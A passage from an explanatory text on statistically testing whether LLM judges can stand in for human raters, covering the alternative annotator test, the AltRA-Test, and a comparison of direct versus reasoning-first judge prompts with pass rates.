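The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than the human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the raters, which means two of the three in the example.

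They also compared direct and step-by-step prompts on five datasets, and reasoning lowered performance in 45% of cases. One dataset contains ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, which is close to warmth. The figures are the estimated probability that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

| Judge | Direct | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
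| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The differences are small and the models date from 2024, but they give no sign that reasoning helps.

This test requires the same people to rate every text, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws texts and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and measures how much the agreement falls. The judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than a margin, by default

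0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

If the people in the example agree at 0.45, the margin is 0.055. In simulations with 200 texts, the test accepted judges that were less noisy than people 98% of the time and noisier ones less than 5% of the time.

Omar and colleagues tried 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets. Direct prompts passed in 37.3% of them and step-by-step prompts in 35.3%. A majority vote over different prompts passed most often, in 41.3%. They recommend the test only where people's agreement is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1.

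A pass doesn't show which prompt is better, since the warmth judge could pass with all three. To choose between prompts, Omar and colleagues suggest comparing the average agreement of the mixed panels. The researcher can also put a paired bootstrap interval around the difference between those averages.
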